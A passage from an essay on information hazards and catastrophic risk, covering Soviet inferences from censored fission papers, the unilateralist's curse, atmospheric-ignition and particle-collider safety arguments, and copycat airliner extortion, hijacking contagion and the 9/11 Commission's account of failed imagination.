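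The silence also misled allies. French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weart believes the American result could have redirected them too. The Americans could have avoided this problem by sending the result privately to Britain.

### Flyorov notices the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by neutrons. In 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

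The computer scientist Steven Bellovin uses this story in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) to argue that suppression does more harm than it seems to. He writes that the censors may have hidden important details but gave away "the high-order bit", the most important piece of information, which was that the subject was worth pursuing even in wartime. In Bostrom's terms, they revealed the idea while protecting the data.

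How much a reader can learn from a silence depends on what else could explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret bomb project. The papers have a 90 per cent chance of stopping if the project exists, and still a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't, because war also moves physicists to other work. When the papers stop, the reader should raise the estimate to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25 per cent. If the papers were just as likely to stop without a project, the reader would learn nothing from their absence. Censors can therefore make a silence less informative by letting plenty of harmless work through, or by imposing it before anyone expects papers on the subject, whereas the Americans imposed theirs after more than a year of exciting publications.

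The rest of the evidence does not fit well with Bellovin's claim that Flyorov's observation was "arguably" the crucial factor in the Soviet decision. The idea of a Soviet bomb was older than Flyorov's letter. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov urged military work on atomic energy, relying on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). That April, an expert at the Radium Institute in Leningrad reviewed proposals by Maslov and his colleagues and replied that practical use of nuclear energy was "a more or less distant prospect" (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941, reproduced by the Wilson Center). Soviet leaders therefore had access to the idea but no reason to think it urgent.

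Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest in a fission weapon to secret reports that Britain and America were working on one. The reports arrived shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, at first suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, material from the British spy John Cairncross, and later from a source inside the British project, eased some of his doubts. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, which the Wilson Center attributes to both intelligence reports and the urging of Soviet scientists. Even in Scientific Russia's admiring account, Flyorov returned from the front only after intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

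The letter probably played a supporting part. It may have carried extra weight with suspicious officials because Flyorov had reached his conclusion without seeing the spies' reports, but that is a guess. The Soviet Union would very likely have found out anyway, so the silence did the Americans little harm in this case. A rival without good spies would have learned more from the silence.

### The unilateralist's curse

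Szilard's plan needed every laboratory to cooperate, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end it. Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, so harmful acts happen too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the world and their judgements are right on average. In the same way, the winner of an auction tends to overpay because the winner is whoever most overestimated the item's value.

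Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, and that each of *N* scientists has a chance *p* of wrongly judging that it would do good. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten scientists and a 5 per cent chance of error each, that is about 40 per cent. With twenty, it is 64 per cent.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, but the physicists of 1939 didn't. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all thought a bomb was remote, and all doubted that anyone could keep the secret. If ten people always make the same mistake together, the chance of publication is only 5 per cent, but when they are wrong, none of them can correct the others.

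Joliot is also an imperfect example, because he worried about credit and funding as well as the common good. Bostrom and his coauthors use Rotblat instead. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues what he knew. Bostrom and his coauthors write that this triggered the British bomb project, which seems to overstate his part, because other British physicists had already responded to the French papers.

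They propose three kinds of remedy:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Szilard tried this by letter and cable. It doesn't always produce agreement, and the evidence may itself be the dangerous information.
- Each person can become more cautious without consulting anyone, by asking how good the act would look if everyone else who could do it had decided against it. Careful bidders lower their bids at auctions for the same reason.
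- People can go on disagreeing but leave the decision to the group, by following an institution's rules or taking a vote. Fermi did this in March 1939, when he agreed to delay publication because the majority at a meeting with Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to.

In the worked example, a majority vote would cut the chance of wrongly publishing from 40 per cent to about three in a million, because at least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake independently. Real votes are far less reliable because voters share assumptions.

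The obvious objection to deferring to a group is that the group can be wrong and may suppress a warning that people need. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that a fair vote might include outsiders as well as those able to leak, and that people may remember lone dissenters whose actions turned out well more readily than those who did damage. They also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, perhaps because other pressures to conform were strong.

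*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* puts more weight on those pressures. It argues that dissenters already risk prison, lawsuits and their careers, so a principle of conformity would mostly slow progress further. It allows for caution about weapons technology, but holds that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone matter little. Fission is an awkward case for that claim, because in April 1939 several of the world's best physicists did not understand the danger, and Joliot's team helped start official research in at least two countries.

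Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful way to decide when to worry about the curse. He points out that society often manages the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. The curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and fission in 1939 fit all three descriptions.

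Even so, a vote might not have helped Szilard. Rabi told him that everyone else in the Columbia group opposed withholding the results, so a vote there would have favoured publication. By early April, after weeks of lobbying, a wider vote that included the British and the Danes might have favoured withholding them. Szilard could also have deferred to the group about publication and still warned others. That summer he drafted the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. Ellsberg did not have that option, because he wanted to warn the public.

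## Igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders: ruling out a disaster by calculation

Some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that it might set fire to the air and kill everyone. An enemy had nothing to gain from that idea, so only the chance of an accident mattered. It was hard to find out whether the danger was real, because the obvious test was to explode a bomb. Particle physicists faced the same difficulty half a century later, when people asked whether a new machine could destroy the Earth. Both times, scientists tried to rule out the disaster by calculation, and everyone else had to decide how far to trust them.

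### Whether the air could burn

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work, and Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to Chicago to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory there. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said he thought Teller was very quickly convinced.

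Bethe was so sure the bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere that the possibility never crossed his mind at the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. He worried instead that a part he had helped design wouldn't work. But the evidence at the time was weaker than his confidence suggests. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could call ignition impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the comparison.

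The fullest surviving argument is LA-602, a 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. It compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that energy. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast fragments that heat the nuclei around them. Some of that heat passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it at every temperature, the reaction dies out wherever it starts.

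The three authors had no measurement of the fusion rate, so they used a deliberately high one based on the size of the nuclei. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains throughout. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor" and were troubled that it shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their figure of about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

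According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse. The real safety margin was therefore far larger than 1.6. However, the report ended by acknowledging that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

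That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure the fusion rates directly. Alexander Zucker, a young scientist who helped measure them, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke write that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed, while Wiescher's other article says that the measurements confirmed Teller's estimate. On either account, nitrogen fused no more readily than the report had assumed. The experiment tested the weakest premise of the argument using only a small beam of nuclei, which did not put the atmosphere at risk.

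The public could not check any of this because LA-602 stayed classified until 1979. Before the underwater tests of 1946, the admiral in charge promised, correctly, that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the sea or destroy gravity, but his listeners had only his word for it.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, and it does not appear in the report. According to the physicist Adrian Kent's account of the interview in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

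Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton could easily have corrected her and apparently never did. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe said instead that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". This explanation fits the evidence better, because it accounts for Compton's silence and because Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

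The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the risk, but if Buck reported it correctly, it shows roughly how large a chance of ending human life Compton would have accepted to get the bomb. Kent notes that the figure caused no controversy among Buck's readers.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

A particle collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei, and some people feared that it would make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but added, apparently as an afterthought, that the machine might produce strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but he had given people something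 new to worry about, and questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media.

The *Sunday Times* of London ran a story headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), everything in the story had already been discussed in the *Physical Review* or *Scientific American*. As with an attention hazard, publicity for something already known had large effects, but here the effects were alarm and a safety review, and there was no attacker whom the publicity could help.

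Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Brookhaven's director appointed a committee, with Wilczek on it, to look into this and other disasters. The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold:

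- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to matter.
- The collider can make such a lump.
- The lump has a negative charge, since a positive one would repel nuclei.

Theory counted against all four. The reviewers also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The reviewers calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Since the Moon is still there, dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare or impossible.

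The comparison is weak in one respect: a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly onward at great speed and might break up before it stopped, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. But that argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star and yet last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues replied that such loopholes weaken only the evidence from space and don't make a strangelet any easier to produce. Kent agreed on this point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), which described ways both arguments could fail.

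### How small a risk is small enough

Kent mainly objected to how the physicists interpreted their numbers, which were upper limits on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth in ten years of running. The last column of the table multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive.

| Source of the limit | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
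| Stars, main limit | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent stresses that they are all compatible with zero risk, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead with the experiment even if the true risk were that high. Kent thinks it is clear that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

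In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers were much too relaxed about this. Their limits were ten times higher than those in the table, and they described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The second team claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although their own limit rises to 100 per cent over that period. After Kent objected, the Brookhaven reviewers removed their reassurances, said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and based their case on the physics. Kent considered this scientifically adequate. But he understood that the government had authorised the collider partly based on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

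For a better standard, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which reject any risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling that limit down in proportion for an accident that kills six billion gives about 10^-15 per year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowers the limit to about 10^-22 per year.

Kent also considered several objections. One is that physics research has benefits, and a discovery might save many lives. He accepts this as a possible reason to run a risk, but not as a reason to call the risk negligible. Another is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones people already live with. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about 10^-8 a year, five times the yearly limit that the second team got from the stars, so RHIC would pass that test by a fairly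 narrow margin.

The argument from 120 deaths seems hard to refute. The figure of 10^-22 is much less well supported, because one could justify forbidding almost anything by multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes.

### Why survival is weak evidence

The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence that cosmic accidents rarely destroy planets. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that even if such accidents destroyed most planets, the inhabitants of the rest would still look back on a long and safe history. Similarly, a room full of skydivers will report that their two parachutes have never both failed, however bad the parachutes are, because anyone whose parachutes had both failed would probably be dead.

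This matters less for disasters that people could have observed and survived. Astronomers can see distant stars explode, and people might well have survived the loss of the Moon, so the strangelet limits are largely unaffected. But the Brookhaven reviewers also considered vacuum decay, the possibility that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reviewers reasoned that about 10^47 comparable natural collisions had already occurred close enough for the effects to have reached the Earth, which put RHIC's chance of triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10^-36. Nobody could survive vacuum decay to observe it, so that number is much less reassuring than it looks.

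Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way around the problem. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before it had much time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They took the Brookhaven review to show that colliders cause at least a thousand times fewer dangerous events than nature does, and so put the risk from colliders below 10^-12 a year.

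In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the date of the Earth's formation provides no evidence about disasters that can strike only once a planet exists, such as asteroid impacts. He is right, but vacuum decay would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet, and the revised version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date mainly for that case. Kent's more serious objection is that, on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, colliders are only ten times safer than nature, not a thousand. This would raise the upper limit on collider risk to 10^-10 a year, 100,000 times higher than the standard he derived from the radiation rules.

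Survival bias also affects how much comfort to take from experience. Wiescher and Langanke treat the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb in 1961 as experimental proof that even an explosion that size doesn't ignite the air, but if it had, nobody would be here to say so. Years of safe running at a collider are weaker evidence than they seem for the same reason. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence because the scientists could have got a frightening result and lived to report it.

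### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By the time CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was ready to start its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the public worried mostly about black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predicted that the LHC could make microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed from a black hole. In 2001 two theorists suggested using colliders to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics sensibly asked why anyone should rely on it for safety if it still needed testing.

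The main answer came from Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Their case has three layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails:

1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes decay quickly.
2. If they don't decay, they probably can't shed their electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
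3. If they are both stable and neutral, they grow either slowly or quickly. Slow growth would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime. Fast growth would also happen in white dwarfs and neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, which can stop black holes that would fly straight through the Earth. Cosmic rays have struck these stars for billions of years, and astronomers can see that they have survived.

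The third layer is the most convincing, because it assumes that the first two fail and because people could have observed the stars' destruction from a safe distance. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applies the same kind of analysis to a proposed machine several times more powerful.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of odds below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. The article objects that the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be vastly greater than the calculated chance of disaster.

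### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that people care about also has to include argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is itself wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

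P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion (10^-9), but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under 10^-9. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Replacing the report's 10^-9 with Mangano's 10^-40 still leaves the total at about one in a million, so beyond a certain point a smaller calculated risk barely changes the total.

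The extra uncertainty is as likely to lower an ordinary risk estimate as to raise it, but it can hardly lower one that is already almost zero.

Experts do make the kinds of mistake the formula allows for. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers came from the laboratory that had produced LA-602, understood the theory, and knew what was at stake.

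### Where the other two numbers come from

Ord and colleagues have some evidence for the first of the two one-in-a-thousand figures, although both could be called guesses. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physics may well be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The second team's strangelet paper needed about 30 steps to reach its limit, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall.

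They said much less about the second figure, the risk if the argument fails. To show why it matters, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument.

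That seems too pessimistic, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in the reasoning about vacuum decay after RHIC had been running for five years, and closing the gap revealed no new danger. If A stands only for the argument from the Moon, a strangelet disaster would still require all four conditions to hold even if A failed. If we give each condition an invented chance of 1 per cent and treat them as independent, the risk is 10^-8, far below 0.15 per cent. The assumption of independence is weak, because a serious error in the theory of quarks could make several of the conditions more likely at once.

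Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are a harder case, because physicists had described ways they could cause a disaster and then found each very unlikely. Ord and colleagues also concede that their own paper may be wrong. But even someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of that should put the risk in the worked example at about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

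Their more useful reply to the charge of guesswork is that further arguments can reduce the estimated risk. If a second safety argument also has a one in a thousand chance of failing and shares no assumptions with the first, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the risk from argument failure drops from 10^-6 to 10^-9. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that risk can't fall below 10^-7. The agreement among physicists in 1939, who all thought a bomb was remote, had the same weakness. Kent points out that the RHIC limits from the Moon and the stars relied on some of the same theory as the case against strangelets.

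Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show there is a danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Kent wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone built the machine. He also thought Brookhaven could have lowered its limits substantially with more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments. Searches at lower-energy accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN had already found no strangelets, and Jaffe and colleagues believed those machines were more likely than RHIC to make one.

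## Aircraft attacks: a bomb film that was copied and the surprise of 11 September

Many people have had reasons to threaten or seize an airliner, whereas no attacker had a use for a burning atmosphere. After a television film described a crime against an airliner in 1966, some of its viewers copied it. American officials had described aircraft being used as weapons several times before 11 September 2001, but almost nobody developed a defence against such an attack.

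### The Doomsday Flight

On 13 December 1966 the American network NBC broadcast *The Doomsday Flight*, a thriller written by Rod Serling. In it, a disturbed former airline mechanic hides a bomb on an airliner and phones the company to demand money. According to /Film's *How The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Started A Bomb Threat Epidemic*, the first real threat came in before the broadcast had finished, and airlines received eight threats in six days. Serling told reporters he wished he had written a stagecoach drama instead.

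Eight threats in six days proves little unless we know how many came in an ordinary week. John Shaffer, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave better evidence in August 1971, when he asked 500 television stations not to show the film again. He told them that local airlines received significantly more anonymous telephone threats each time a station showed it, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*. The report gives no figures, but if threats rose in each city after the film was shown there, coincidence is unlikely.

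By then the film had a much more serious imitator. In May 1971 a man calling himself "Mr Brown" told the Australian airline Qantas that there was a bomb on its flight from Sydney to Hong Kong. Lowe recounts in *Slice of Life* that the caller directed officials to a real bomb in a locker at Sydney airport and said that a similar one was on the plane, which had 128 people aboard. According to Obituaries Australia, the crew pulled out panels to look for it and told passengers only that they were searching for "an object". Qantas paid A$500,000, and the plane turned out to have no bomb.

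Police arrested "Mr Brown", whose real name was Peter Macari, that August. London Air Travel's *The 1971 Qantas Bomb Hoax* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison and that police eventually found a little over half the money. He admitted the film had inspired him, according to /Film's *The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Wrote 'Speed On An Airplane' Decades Before*, and witnesses claimed he had said after watching it that this would be a good way to make money.

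Shaffer's request had little direct effect. The FAA had no power over broadcasters, and only 20 of the 500 stations replied that they would stop showing the film, though the agency expected the distributor to withdraw it. The request may also have created an attention hazard, since newspapers as far away as Sydney reported it and summarized the plot.

The film's protective effect (*d*) was probably close to zero, because Serling was not trying to warn anyone and an airline that receives a credible threat has little choice but to search the plane. If so, publishing the idea was worse than keeping quiet unless every would-be extortionist would have thought of the crime anyway.

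### Why successes spread

The extortionist in the film dies before he can collect the money, so the people who copied him were copying a failure. This is less odd than it sounds, because a hoax call costs the caller very little. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, start from the assumption that a crime becomes more likely when

*p* × benefits > (1 − *p*) × costs,

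where *p* is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. Rearranging this, the crime looks worthwhile if *p* is greater than costs ÷ (benefits + costs). Suppose failure would be four times as bad for a hijacker as success would be good. He then needs to think he has more than an 80 per cent chance. If failure costs a hoax caller only a tenth of what success would bring, he needs about 9 per cent. The idea alone may be enough for the caller, but the hijacker needs evidence that it works.

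In November 1971, an American hijacker using the name D. B. Cooper took over an airliner by threatening to blow it up, extorted $200,000, parachuted out and disappeared. Hijackings for money peaked in the United States in 1972. A huge audience had already seen the idea of extorting money from an airline on screen in 1966, so the timing suggests that Cooper's escape mattered more than the idea did.

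The best-known measurement of such imitation is Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972, which Dugan and colleagues summarise. Holden built a mathematical model in which each hijacking could raise the rate of later attempts, and fitted it separately to successes and failures, and to hijackings for transport (usually to Cuba) and for extortion. Failed attempts had no measurable effect on later ones, and neither did hijackings abroad. Successful American hijackings led to more of the same type:

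| Purpose of the successful hijacking | Further attempts per success | Median delay | Share of attempts due to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.75 | 60 days | 53% |
| Extortion | 2 | 44 days | 85% |

These figures also show roughly how close the extortion wave came to sustaining itself. If each success led to two attempts, and 85 per cent of attempts were imitations, then about 43 per cent of attempts must have succeeded. At that rate, one hijacker acting on his own initiative would eventually lead to an average of nearly seven attempts, including his own. If half of the attempts had succeeded, each would have produced one more on average, and the wave would have continued until something else stopped it.

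Besides imitation, lax security could explain why successful hijackings are followed by more attempts, because it would produce both even if no hijacker had heard of any other. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor of this kind could also affect their own study of 826 hijackings around the world between 1947 and 1985. They found that the next attempt came sooner after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. For flights from American airports, the estimated effect was the same size but not statistically significant. They found no such effect for terrorist hijackings, but had only 123 to study. Porter and White's later *Self-exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorism*, which studied 454 terrorist attacks in Indonesia, found that attacks increased after successful ones.

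If successful hijackings inspire others, a defence that prevents one also prevents those it would have inspired. The FAA set up a task force on hijacking in February 1969, but airlines had enough political influence to block anything that might inconvenience passengers, as Koerner (2013) explains in *The Skies Belong to Us*. American airports did not get metal detectors until January 1973. A month later the FAA required police at passenger checkpoints, and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Dugan and colleagues' estimates imply that these measures together cut the rate of new attempts on flights from American airports by about 80 per cent. The estimated cut for terrorist hijackings was nearly half, but there were so few cases that it could have been due to chance.

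### What officials had imagined before 11 September

The FAA counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and weren't immediately arrested or killed. By that definition, the hijackings of 11 September 2001 were failures. When the agency wrote the definition, it was thinking of hijackers who wanted to get away.

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report, blames the surprise on failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Yet it lists many people who had thought of something close to using an airliner as a weapon. In early 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told police in the Philippines that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard, but could not confirm, that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into the World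 Trade Center.

Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about aircraft attacks since at least the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. He told the 9/11 Commission that this worry came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. In 1998 he ran an exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the President to decide what the pilots were allowed to do, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without resolving this.

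Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) advises policymakers to say when they take ideas from fiction, put those ideas into specific scenarios and ask experts to contribute. Clarke had done at least the last two. His exercise found a real gap in the defences, but he didn't, or couldn't, get the rest of the government to work on it.

Other officials considered suicide hijackings but dismissed them. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the attacks Osama bin Laden might try. Its analysts judged this unlikely because they assumed the hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide attack would not allow. Military planners at the command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it because they thought it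 was too unrealistic and would distract from practising for a war in Korea.

Secrecy would have done little to prevent the 11 September attacks. Al-Qaeda did read Western warnings about biological weapons, but it had already used suicide bombers in trucks and a boat, and the Commission thought using planes was only a small step further. The likelihood of independent discovery (*r*) was therefore high, and the published and unpublished scenarios failed mainly because they led to so few defensive measures.

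### Making imagination routine

The Commission wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", so that it would not depend on one official's taste in novels. It took its method from work that intelligence agencies had done since Pearl Harbor, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The method has four steps, and the Commission describes what the government had left undone at each:

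1. **Imagine the attack.** The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed, from the enemy's point of view, how someone might use an aircraft as a weapon. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown what the terrorists lacked, which was someone willing to die who could fly a large jet.
2. **Find its warning signs.** One would have been suspected terrorists training to fly large jets. Nobody drew up a list.
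3. **Collect information on them.** Without a list, nobody was looking for reports like the one an FBI agent sent from Arizona in July 2001 about possible terrorists at flight schools. That August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and it had no effect on the warnings they gave.
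4. **Build defences.** Nobody examined the layers of protection around an airliner with suicidal hijackers in mind. Doing so could have led to stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and different instructions for crews.

The Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". That is fair, but the methods look easier in hindsight because the Commission knew which scenario to apply them to. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. The agencies could have collected information on only a few of the most dangerous possibilities, and the FAA's analysts had called suicide hijacking a last resort. The scenario might well have been dropped after the first step unless the red team, the people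 assigned to think like the enemy, had changed the analysts' minds.

### The case against movie plots

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks that governments already spend too much on particular scenarios, which he calls movie-plot threats because they are so specific that they resemble film plots. *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (Schneier, 2005) gives the example of airport staff making everyone take off their shoes because one man had tried to hide a bomb in his. Such a defence works only if the planners guess the plot correctly. If they spend billions protecting underground trains and terrorists bomb a bus, the money is wasted. Even if the planners guess correctly, the terrorists may just attack somewhere else.

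As a made-up example, suppose attackers are equally likely to choose any of 20 plots. A perfect defence against one plot prevents at most 5 per cent of attacks, and none if the attackers simply choose another. Better emergency care that saves one victim in ten, whatever the plot, does more good. Schneier would therefore spend the money on emergency response, and on intelligence and investigation that can stop terrorists "regardless of what their plans are".

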